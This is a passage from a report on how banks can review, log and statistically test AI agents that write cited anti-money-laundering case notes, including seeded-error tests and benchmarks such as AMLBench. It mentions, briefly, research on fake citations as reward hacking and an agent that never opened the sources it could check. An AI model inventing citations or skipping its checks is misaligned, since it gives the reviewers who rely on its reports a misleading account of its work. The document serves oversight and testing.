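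Most of the claims the reviewer doesn't open will be dates, amounts and addresses, which ordinary software can compare with the stored fields. The short review is reasonable if the software has already compared all of them. If it skipped some, perhaps because they came from a scanned letter, those should be added to the reviewer's list.

### How often people open citations

Even the short review assumes that the reviewer opens eight citations. Most people open few unless somebody requires it.

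*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 303 people recruited online. Each participant was asked to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations. Some groups saw relevant citations, and others saw citations taken at random from other people's questions.

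In a study by Ding and colleagues, participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8 percent. Checking only required moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. Participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, but five citations earned no more trust than one did. Even random citations raised trust, although less than relevant ones did. When participants checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Checking may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check.

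In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but did not mention the references. The students had no particular reason to look for errors. They engaged most with ChatGPT's references, pointing at about 22 percent and clicking about 12 percent. They rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 for most of the chatbots, including some with less accurate references.

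People click sources even less in ordinary web searches. Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they very rarely clicked the sources in Google's AI summaries. PPC Land's *ai search summaries reduce link clicks for google users* reports that they did so in 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary.

People describe their own habits much more favorably. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US users of AI chatbots, and 94.7 percent said they sometimes but not always verified answers. The survey and the experiments involved different people and tasks, but the gap is a good reason for a bank to log what reviewers open instead of asking them.

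The 12 reviewers of academic papers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) also checked only some of a paper's citations, and they generally considered citations less important than other parts of the paper.

Unlike all these groups, a bank's reviewer is accountable for the decision and can usually open the evidence inside the same system. But the reviewer also sees many similar notes, most of them correct. In a commentary on AI-written medical notes, Bala (2026) describes a pilot in which 94.7 percent of notes had no serious errors, and argues that such accuracy tempts clinicians to stop checking. One of the notes with a serious error listed diabetes for a patient who didn't have it.

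*For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes from speech-recognition software from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. An agent's mistake may be harder to spot, because it can fit its sentence perfectly, whereas a misheard word often looks out of place. For newer AI-written notes, *From authoring to editing* points out that published studies mostly measure time and workload. They don't establish whether clinicians catch the errors, or even whether they review the notes.

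### Four ways to display the evidence

A bare reference number is the easiest display to build and takes up little space, but the reviewer has to leave the sentence to learn anything from it. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, even irrelevant citations raised trust, so a reviewer may trust a page full of numbers without opening any of them.

A better display for text puts the source beside the note and highlights the matching passage when the reviewer points at a claim. Kambhamettu and colleagues tested these links with 20 people, mostly from a hospital's patient and family advisory council. The participants read AI summaries of medical notes and answered questions about them. They had the links for only half of the questions.

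When the summary contained an error, participants answered 70 percent of the questions correctly with the links and 12.5 percent without. The links also cut the average time from 2.9 to 1.8 minutes. Confidence did not differ significantly, so participants who had no links were mostly wrong but about as confident as those who had them. When the summary was correct, the links still saved time, but the rise in correct answers from 75 to 90 percent was not statistically significant.

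This result is far better than SymGen's, where links made readers faster and more confident but no better at finding errors. The questions may explain part of the difference. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked about the details the summaries had got wrong, which led readers to the right passage. A reviewer of a case note gets no such hint, but the bank's software could supply one by showing a question beside each selected claim, such as "Which details besides the name connect these two men?"

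The links can also be wrong. A language model added them after writing the summary, and experts judged 129 of 159 completely correct. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a link to an unrelated passage could make a claim look better supported than it is, and that easy links could discourage people from reading the whole source. For an important document, the reviewer should be able to see the text around the highlighted passage without another click.

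For a computed figure, the display should show the steps of the calculation and the rows behind it. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested a similar display on statistics about an online shop. Their participants used data analysis in their jobs. Ninety people rated ten statements, four of them wrong, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements, another also saw the program code and its output, and a third saw the steps and results in a small panel:

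| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Steps and results, with errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

Two of the wrong statements came from a missing filter. One gave email's share of visits among customers aged 45 to 70, but the calculation included customers of every age. This is the same kind of mistake as including a reversed deposit in a cash total.

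The software had already marked the errors in red, so the panel's apparent effectiveness mainly shows that people believe a warning. In a separate experiment with another 90 people, where every statement was correct and nothing was red, the panel raised the average rating from 0.93 to 2.55. If the software misses an error, the panel might make a wrong total more convincing. Law and colleagues didn't test that case, and they measured ratings instead of decisions.

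The group with the code rated wrong statements close to zero, so on average they could not tell whether the statements were right. Few bank reviewers will do better with twenty lines of SQL. The display should state the query's conditions in words, such as "Cash deposits to account A-4471 in March 2026, excluding one reversed deposit of $9,200", and list the rows underneath.

The fourth display is a visible mark on claims that the software could not verify. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people about marks that show how confident a chatbot is. The participants disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and some changed their interpretation during the interview. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

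In Warren and colleagues' experiment with 5,151 people, marks showing confidence or sources had only small effects on first impressions of an answer. The effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Each participant saw one example about gardening, mathematics or medicine, so the experiment can't show how reviewers respond when they see the same mark hundreds of times.

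A mark in a case note should show what was and wasn't checked, for example "Amount matches the payment record; purpose of payment not checked". A general green tick could lead the reviewer to skip checking the purpose too. The warning about unchecked details has to stay beside the claim, because a reviewer may never open a separate list of problems.

### Whether to show the agent's conclusion first

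Most notes begin with a recommendation, which can influence how the reviewer reads everything after it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the clearest measurement of this effect, a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

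| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Unlike a cited case note, a mammogram has no citations that would expose a bad suggestion. A useful agent at a bank should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, but rare errors may be harder to catch because the reviewer has less reason to expect one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee AI, similarly concludes that judges are difficult to help when they can see the output of a system that is usually right.

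Bank staff describe the same influence. In *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022), investigators could see whether a model rated each alert as high, medium or low risk. One said knowing the rating "absolutely influences the way I would treat an alert". The interview doesn't show how often this influence led to a wrong decision. It was also about a score, and a recommendation with reasons and citations may well be more persuasive.

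*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies, including having the reviewer make an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation. For a case note, the software could first show the alert, the factual claims and their evidence, while hiding the recommendation and judgements such as claim (7). The reviewer would record a provisional decision to close, investigate further or report. The software would then show the agent's conclusion, and the reviewer would explain any change of mind.

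This procedure takes longer, and the reviewer's judgement is only partly independent because the agent chose which facts to include. If it left out the contract for the card readers, the reviewer may also find the wire suspicious, and their agreement will look like confirmation. For a small sample of cases, a second investigator should therefore work from the alert and the bank's records without seeing the note. This is too expensive to do for every alert, but it can reveal facts that the agent tends to omit.

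Reviewers can also become too distrustful. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of the EU's rules on human oversight, warns that measures against over-reliance may lead people to discount correct output. A bank reviewer who does this could close a case that should have been reported. Training should therefore include notes where the agent was right and the reviewer's first impression was wrong.

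### Recording the review

FIS's agent requires an analyst's confirmation before a case closes, and OpenAI's notebook also waits for a person's approval. A single approval shows who accepted the result, but leaves open whether that person read the newspaper article or only the first paragraph of the note. The bank needs a record for each claim that the reviewer checks, such as this invented one:

```
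{
  "case": "C2291",
  "note_version": 2,
  "reviewer": "R-14",
  "claim": "5b",
  "selected_as": "identity link",
  "opened": ["L-02", "E-014", "E-016"],
  "seconds_open": 95,
  "verdict": "not supported",
  "before": "B's director has a conviction for VAT fraud.",
  "after": "The convicted man is a possible match for B's director.",
  "reason": "Only the name and age agree."
}
```

Software can automatically record which items the reviewer opened and the time. The reviewer supplies the verdict and the reason. The record keeps the wording before and after the correction, so the bank can later distinguish the agent's errors from the reviewer's.

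Opening a citation doesn't prove that the reviewer read it. Ouyang and Narechania acknowledge that mouse movements are an incomplete measure of attention, and a reviewer can look at a highlighted passage without touching the mouse. The times at which citations were opened are still useful in extreme cases, such as when a reviewer opens eight within twelve seconds. If the bank sets a target for the number of citations opened, reviewers may click through them without reading.

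The record should also include the warnings that a reviewer rejects. The preliminary study of *CARE* (2026), a system that points out important facts missing from medical summaries, did not record whether clinicians accepted or rejected each warning. It recorded the review times, highlighted sentences and edited summaries of three clinicians, all of them co-authors. When a clinician left a summary unchanged after a warning, the researchers could not tell from the record whether the clinician had considered the missing fact or overlooked it.

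*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree with the system as well as when they disagree. If only disagreement requires an explanation, approval becomes the quickest way to finish. One specific sentence is enough, such as "The customer's 2025 form lists no business that takes cash." A second reviewer can then recheck a random sample of approvals. If several contain the same sentence, or cite a form that the first reviewer never opened, the bank should review that person's other approvals.

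## Measuring how often a system's citations fail

Review records list only the errors that reviewers found in the claims they opened, so a bank needs two separate measurements to learn how often the system fails. It can plant known mistakes, called seeded errors, in test notes and count how many the checkers and reviewers catch. It can also compare a random sample of the agent's own claims with the evidence to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes.

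### Building the test set

Closed cases are the natural place to start, but old case notes are an unreliable answer key because investigators make mistakes too. Two investigators should establish the facts again from the original records without seeing each other's work, and a third should settle any differences. Mistakes in test data can change the result, as wrong birth dates did in Huyut's sanctions test.

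The agent should see the records as they stood on the day of the alert. If it can search today's news, it may find a report of the customer's later arrest. It also shouldn't have access to the old case note. Torres and colleagues gave their model a searchable collection of earlier cases, but included only cases from the training period and excluded anything written after a decision.

The set should include material that causes trouble in practice, such as scanned invoices, common names and articles in several languages. A set with extra difficult cases is good for comparing systems, but the error rate measured on it will be higher than the rate in daily work.

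### Six kinds of seeded error

Each of these changes would make the note on Company A wrong in a different way:

| Kind of error | Change to the note | What should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | The wire cites E-099, which the case does not contain. | Identifier lookup |
| Altered amount | The wire is $181,000 instead of $118,000. | Field match |
| Real transaction under the wrong claim | The wire cites E-006, a genuine but different payment. | Field match |
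| Namesake's record | The note gives B's director the plumber's conviction. | Comparison of the two men's details |
| Wrong date window | The "March" cash total includes deposits from early April. | Recalculation with the stated dates |
| Missing contrary record | The note omits the contract for the card readers, which is still in the evidence store. | Evidence-to-note check |

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, offer a good model for such a test. They planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. A language model made the edits, and software accepted only those that passed an automatic check. A bank needs a similar check because some edits leave the note correct. For example, extending the cash query to 5 April does not change the result if A deposited no cash in those five days.

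The AI reviewers also received an unaltered copy of each paper, so the researchers could count false alarms. Each altered copy held four errors. Zubeldia and colleagues found no sign that the severity of one error affected the detection of the others, but they did not test copies with a single error. Putting only one error in each copy of a case note is safer, since a reviewer who notices one mistake may read the rest more carefully. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented references, likewise changes only one field per error, so the developer can see from the label what went wrong.

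Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that agents make. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested whether generated fake citations resemble real ones by running the detector GPTZero on 2,500 generated fakes and 467 from real documents. The verdicts split about 72 to 28 percent in both groups, which is reassuring, although another detector might have split the two groups differently.

Altering finished notes tests the checkers and reviewers but not the agent. To test the agent, the bank can alter the evidence. It could add the article about the plumber to fifty cases that involve a John Smith, then count the resulting notes in which the agent treats the plumber as the director.

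### Detection rates for each kind of error

A test set with 90 invented identifiers and 10 namesakes would give a checker a score of 90 percent even if it missed every namesake. The bank should therefore report each kind separately. Zubeldia and colleagues' results show how much the rates can differ. The table compares GPT-5.5, working from detailed instructions, with Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which has to retrieve and read the cited papers:

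| Errors detected | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, machine learning | Skepthical, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 76% | 74% | 91% | 78% |
| General | 73% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 61% | 71% | 81% | 77% |

In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 caught 61 percent of all errors but only 18 percent of those that misrepresented a cited paper. It did much better in machine learning, probably because its training data included more of that literature. A bank customer's records aren't in any model's training data, so the astrophysics results are probably the better guide for case notes. Access to the sources alone may not help. The coding agent Claude Code could download the cited astrophysics papers but, according to its logs, never did.

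In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), a study of errors in scientific databases, one check caught 58 percent of seeded errors overall. It caught every error of unit or scale and 78 percent of wrong values copied between reports. It must therefore have caught well under 58 percent of some other kinds.

The bank should also count serious errors separately from trivial ones. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) has a useful format, in which a judge of financial summaries gives each error a severity rating and a type, such as a fact attributed to the wrong company or a missing qualifier. In a case note, an error should be rated serious if it could change the decision, accuse the wrong person or mislead the investigators who read the SAR. Even one wrong digit in a birth date could confirm a false identity link.

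If, for every 1,000 claims, one agent misspells 20 street names and another makes five false accusations, the first has four times the error rate but does far less harm. The misspellings still matter, because the software that misread the street names may also misread account numbers.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose the bank checks 300 randomly chosen claims, each from a different note, and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1 percent. If exactly 1 percent of claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be:

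```
0.99^300  =  0.049
```

A rate of 1 percent would therefore produce a clean sample about one time in twenty. Any higher rate would do so less often, so 1 percent is the 95 percent upper bound. A quick way to calculate this bound after a clean sample is to divide 3 by the number of claims. If the sample does contain errors, the bound is higher:

| Errors found in 300 claims | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
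|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

The usual formula for a margin of error fails when the sample contains no errors. For a rate p among n claims, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, which would then be zero and imply that the agent never makes mistakes. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

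US bank examiners use the same reasoning as the 300-claim example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has its examiners choose a confidence level and the highest exception rate they will tolerate (*Sampling Methodologies*, 2020). These two choices determine the size of the random sample. If the sample contains no exceptions, the examiners can conclude with the chosen confidence that the true rate is below their limit.

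The bound also applies to seeded errors. If a checker catches all 20 namesakes in a test, its true miss rate for namesakes could still be up to 14 percent. To show that the rate is no more than 5 percent, the checker would have to catch all of about 60 namesakes. With six kinds of error, the bank would need about 360 seeded errors.

An error rate of 1 percent per claim may sound low, but a note contains many claims. If errors are independent, the share of 25-claim notes with at least one error is:

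```
1 − 0.99^25  =  0.22
```

To reduce that share to 1 percent, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.04 percent per claim. A bank would have to check roughly 7,500 independent claims without finding an error to demonstrate that rate.

### Why claims from the same note count for less

Errors in a note are often related. One false identity link can produce four false claims, and one bad filter can make a count, a total and a ratio wrong. If wrong claims always came in groups of five, an error rate of 1 percent per claim would affect only 5 percent of 25-claim notes, compared with 22 percent if errors were independent, but each affected note would contain at least five wrong claims.

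This also makes a sample less informative. Three hundred claims from 12 notes reveal less about the agent than 300 claims from 300 notes, because the 12 notes may happen to avoid whatever causes trouble. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, measures the loss:

```
design effect  =  1 + ρ × (claims per note − 1)
```

Here ρ measures how strongly errors in the same note go together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 if all the claims in a note are right or wrong together. Dividing the number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would be equally informative. With an invented ρ of 0.1, a clean sample of 300 claims would mean:

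| Where the 300 claims come from | Design effect | Equivalent independent claims | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 notes, one claim each | 1.0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 100 notes, three claims each | 1.2 | 250 | 1.2% |
| 12 notes, all 25 claims each | 3.4 | 88 | 3.3% |

When several test questions are about the same passage, allowing for this can make the standard error much larger. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that it became about three times as large for one reading test.

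The simplest solution is to draw one claim from each of many notes. If the notes differ in length, software should give longer notes a proportionally higher chance of selection, or claims in short notes will count too much. A bank that has already checked whole notes can estimate its margin of error by repeatedly drawing random sets of notes from its sample, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with groups of related items. This method needs at least about 50 notes, and it can't produce a useful bound if none of them contains an error.

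Errors in separate notes can also have the same cause. If 200 notes use the same faulty cash query, their errors are not independent, even if the sample includes only one claim from each note. The sample should therefore cover different alert types, branches and weeks.

### AMLBench

Public tests could let a bank compare products before buying one. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the closest of these to a real investigation, tests whether agents can trace stolen cryptocurrency. It contains 24 incidents from 2018 to 2025 and about 5.05 million transfers on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record of payments.

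For each incident, the agent receives between 1 and 93 known transfers. It can look up a transfer, list an account's activity or search for possible currency swaps, and it decides which accounts to follow. It then submits the identifiers of all the transfers it considers part of the case. The benchmark compares this list with labels from two earlier studies of cryptocurrency laundering.

Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra once on every case, with a limit of 50 rounds of queries. On average, 81 percent of the transfers it submitted in a case were labeled relevant. Its queries returned 85 percent of the relevant transfers, but its final lists included only 60 percent.

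The averages hide very different failures:

| Case | Relevant transfers | Share that the agent submitted | Share of its submission that was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCX | 129 | 87% | 100% |
| Bitpoint | 52 | 94% | 8% |
| BadgerDAO | 189 | 0.5% | 17% |
| Upbit | 431,719 | 0.4% | 85% |

In the BadgerDAO case, the agent's queries returned all 189 relevant transfers. It submitted six, and the only relevant one was the clue it had started with. In the Upbit case, its queries had returned less than 1 percent of the relevant transfers when it stopped. Neither the 60 percent average nor the pooled figure of about 1.7 percent describes the agent well alone. The average gives all 24 cases equal weight, while the pooled figure mostly reflects three huge cases that contain almost all the transfers.

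Some of the omissions were reasonable. In the Lendf.Me case, the agent left out 193 relevant transfers that it had seen, but 192 of them had an amount of zero. The labels therefore don't always match what an investigator would put in a report.

AMLBench measures whether the agent selects the right records. It doesn't require the agent to write a case note, so it can't measure whether each sentence has a citation or whether the cited record supports it. An agent could score well on AMLBench and still attach the right transfer to the wrong sentence. The benchmark also has no customer files, scanned documents or news articles about namesakes.

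As of November 2026, no public benchmark appears to score the citations in written notes on bank investigations. Torres and colleagues measured citations, but only on synthetic alerts. *Governance at the Boundary* (2026) has agents act as an analyst who checks customers' identities at a retail bank, but it studies the agents' compliance with the bank's policies, not their citations. For now, a bank has to build its own test or ask the vendor for results on the bank's cases.

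### When to test again

A test result applies to the whole system, including the model, its instructions, its tools and the data. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code two sets of instructions without changing the model or tools. The detailed set raised the share of errors Claude Code caught from 29 to 61 percent in astrophysics and from 34 to 73 percent in machine learning. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) reports that changing the software around a fixed model affects how well the model complies with banking rules, and that the effect varies between models.

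| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| New model, prompt or tool | The whole test set |
| New data source | Existing cases that will use it, and new cases built from its records |
| New database schema | Every stored query, then the altered amounts and wrong date windows |
| New checker or threshold | All seeded errors and the unaltered notes |

New material can also make a checker unreliable, even if the software stays the same. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a citation checker had a disagreement rate of 4.3 percent on one batch, within the 8 percent limit the researchers had set in advance. On another batch, the rate was 40 percent when checked by hand. A bank that starts handling alerts from a new country should therefore recheck a sample of the checker's verdicts by hand. It should also run a small fixed set of cases every week, in case a supplier changes a hosted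 model without notice.

A comparison of the old and new versions should use the same cases for both, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose that, after a change, eight claims from different notes go from right to wrong and two go from wrong to right. If the change had no real effect, a result at least this bad would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. That is enough reason to delay the release and test more cases.

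Running each case several times also makes the measured failure rate more precise. In an example by Miller, running each question four times instead of once halves the variance of the average score. Further runs soon stop helping because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, so the bank then needs more cases.

### Adding reviewers' corrections

Corrections from daily work are a good source of realistic test cases, but they give a biased estimate of the error rate because reviewers choose the riskiest claims to check. The OCC similarly says that examiners can use samples selected by judgement to find specific problems, but not to estimate a rate.

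Take 100 notes of 25 claims each. In each note, the reviewer opens seven claims chosen for their importance and one chosen at random from the other 18. The reviewers find 21 errors among the 700 important claims and one among the 100 random ones:

```
errors among all opened claims      22 / 800           =  2.8%
unopened claims counted as right    22 / 2,500         =  0.9%
random claims scaled up by 18       (21 + 18) / 2,500  =  1.6%
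```

The last calculation is correct because each randomly chosen claim represents 18 claims in its note. It is still imprecise, since a single error accounts for almost half of the estimate. It also assumes that the reviewers recognised every error in the claims they opened.

A second person should confirm each correction against the original records before it enters the test set. The bank should add the whole case, including the claims that were right, so that the test also measures false alarms. It should limit the number of near-identical cases, or one common mistake will dominate the results. It also needs to keep adding test cases that deliberately leave out contrary records, because reviewers' corrections rarely cover omissions they didn't notice.

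Developers will want to use the corrections to improve the agent, so the bank can give them some of the cases and keep the others hidden for testing. If developers adjust the prompt until the agent passes every test case, the score will rise even if the agent does no better on new alerts. The hidden cases also have to stay out of the agent's searchable archive of old investigations. Each time the bank adds cases, it should give the test set a new version number and run the current agent on it, so that the next comparison uses the same cases.
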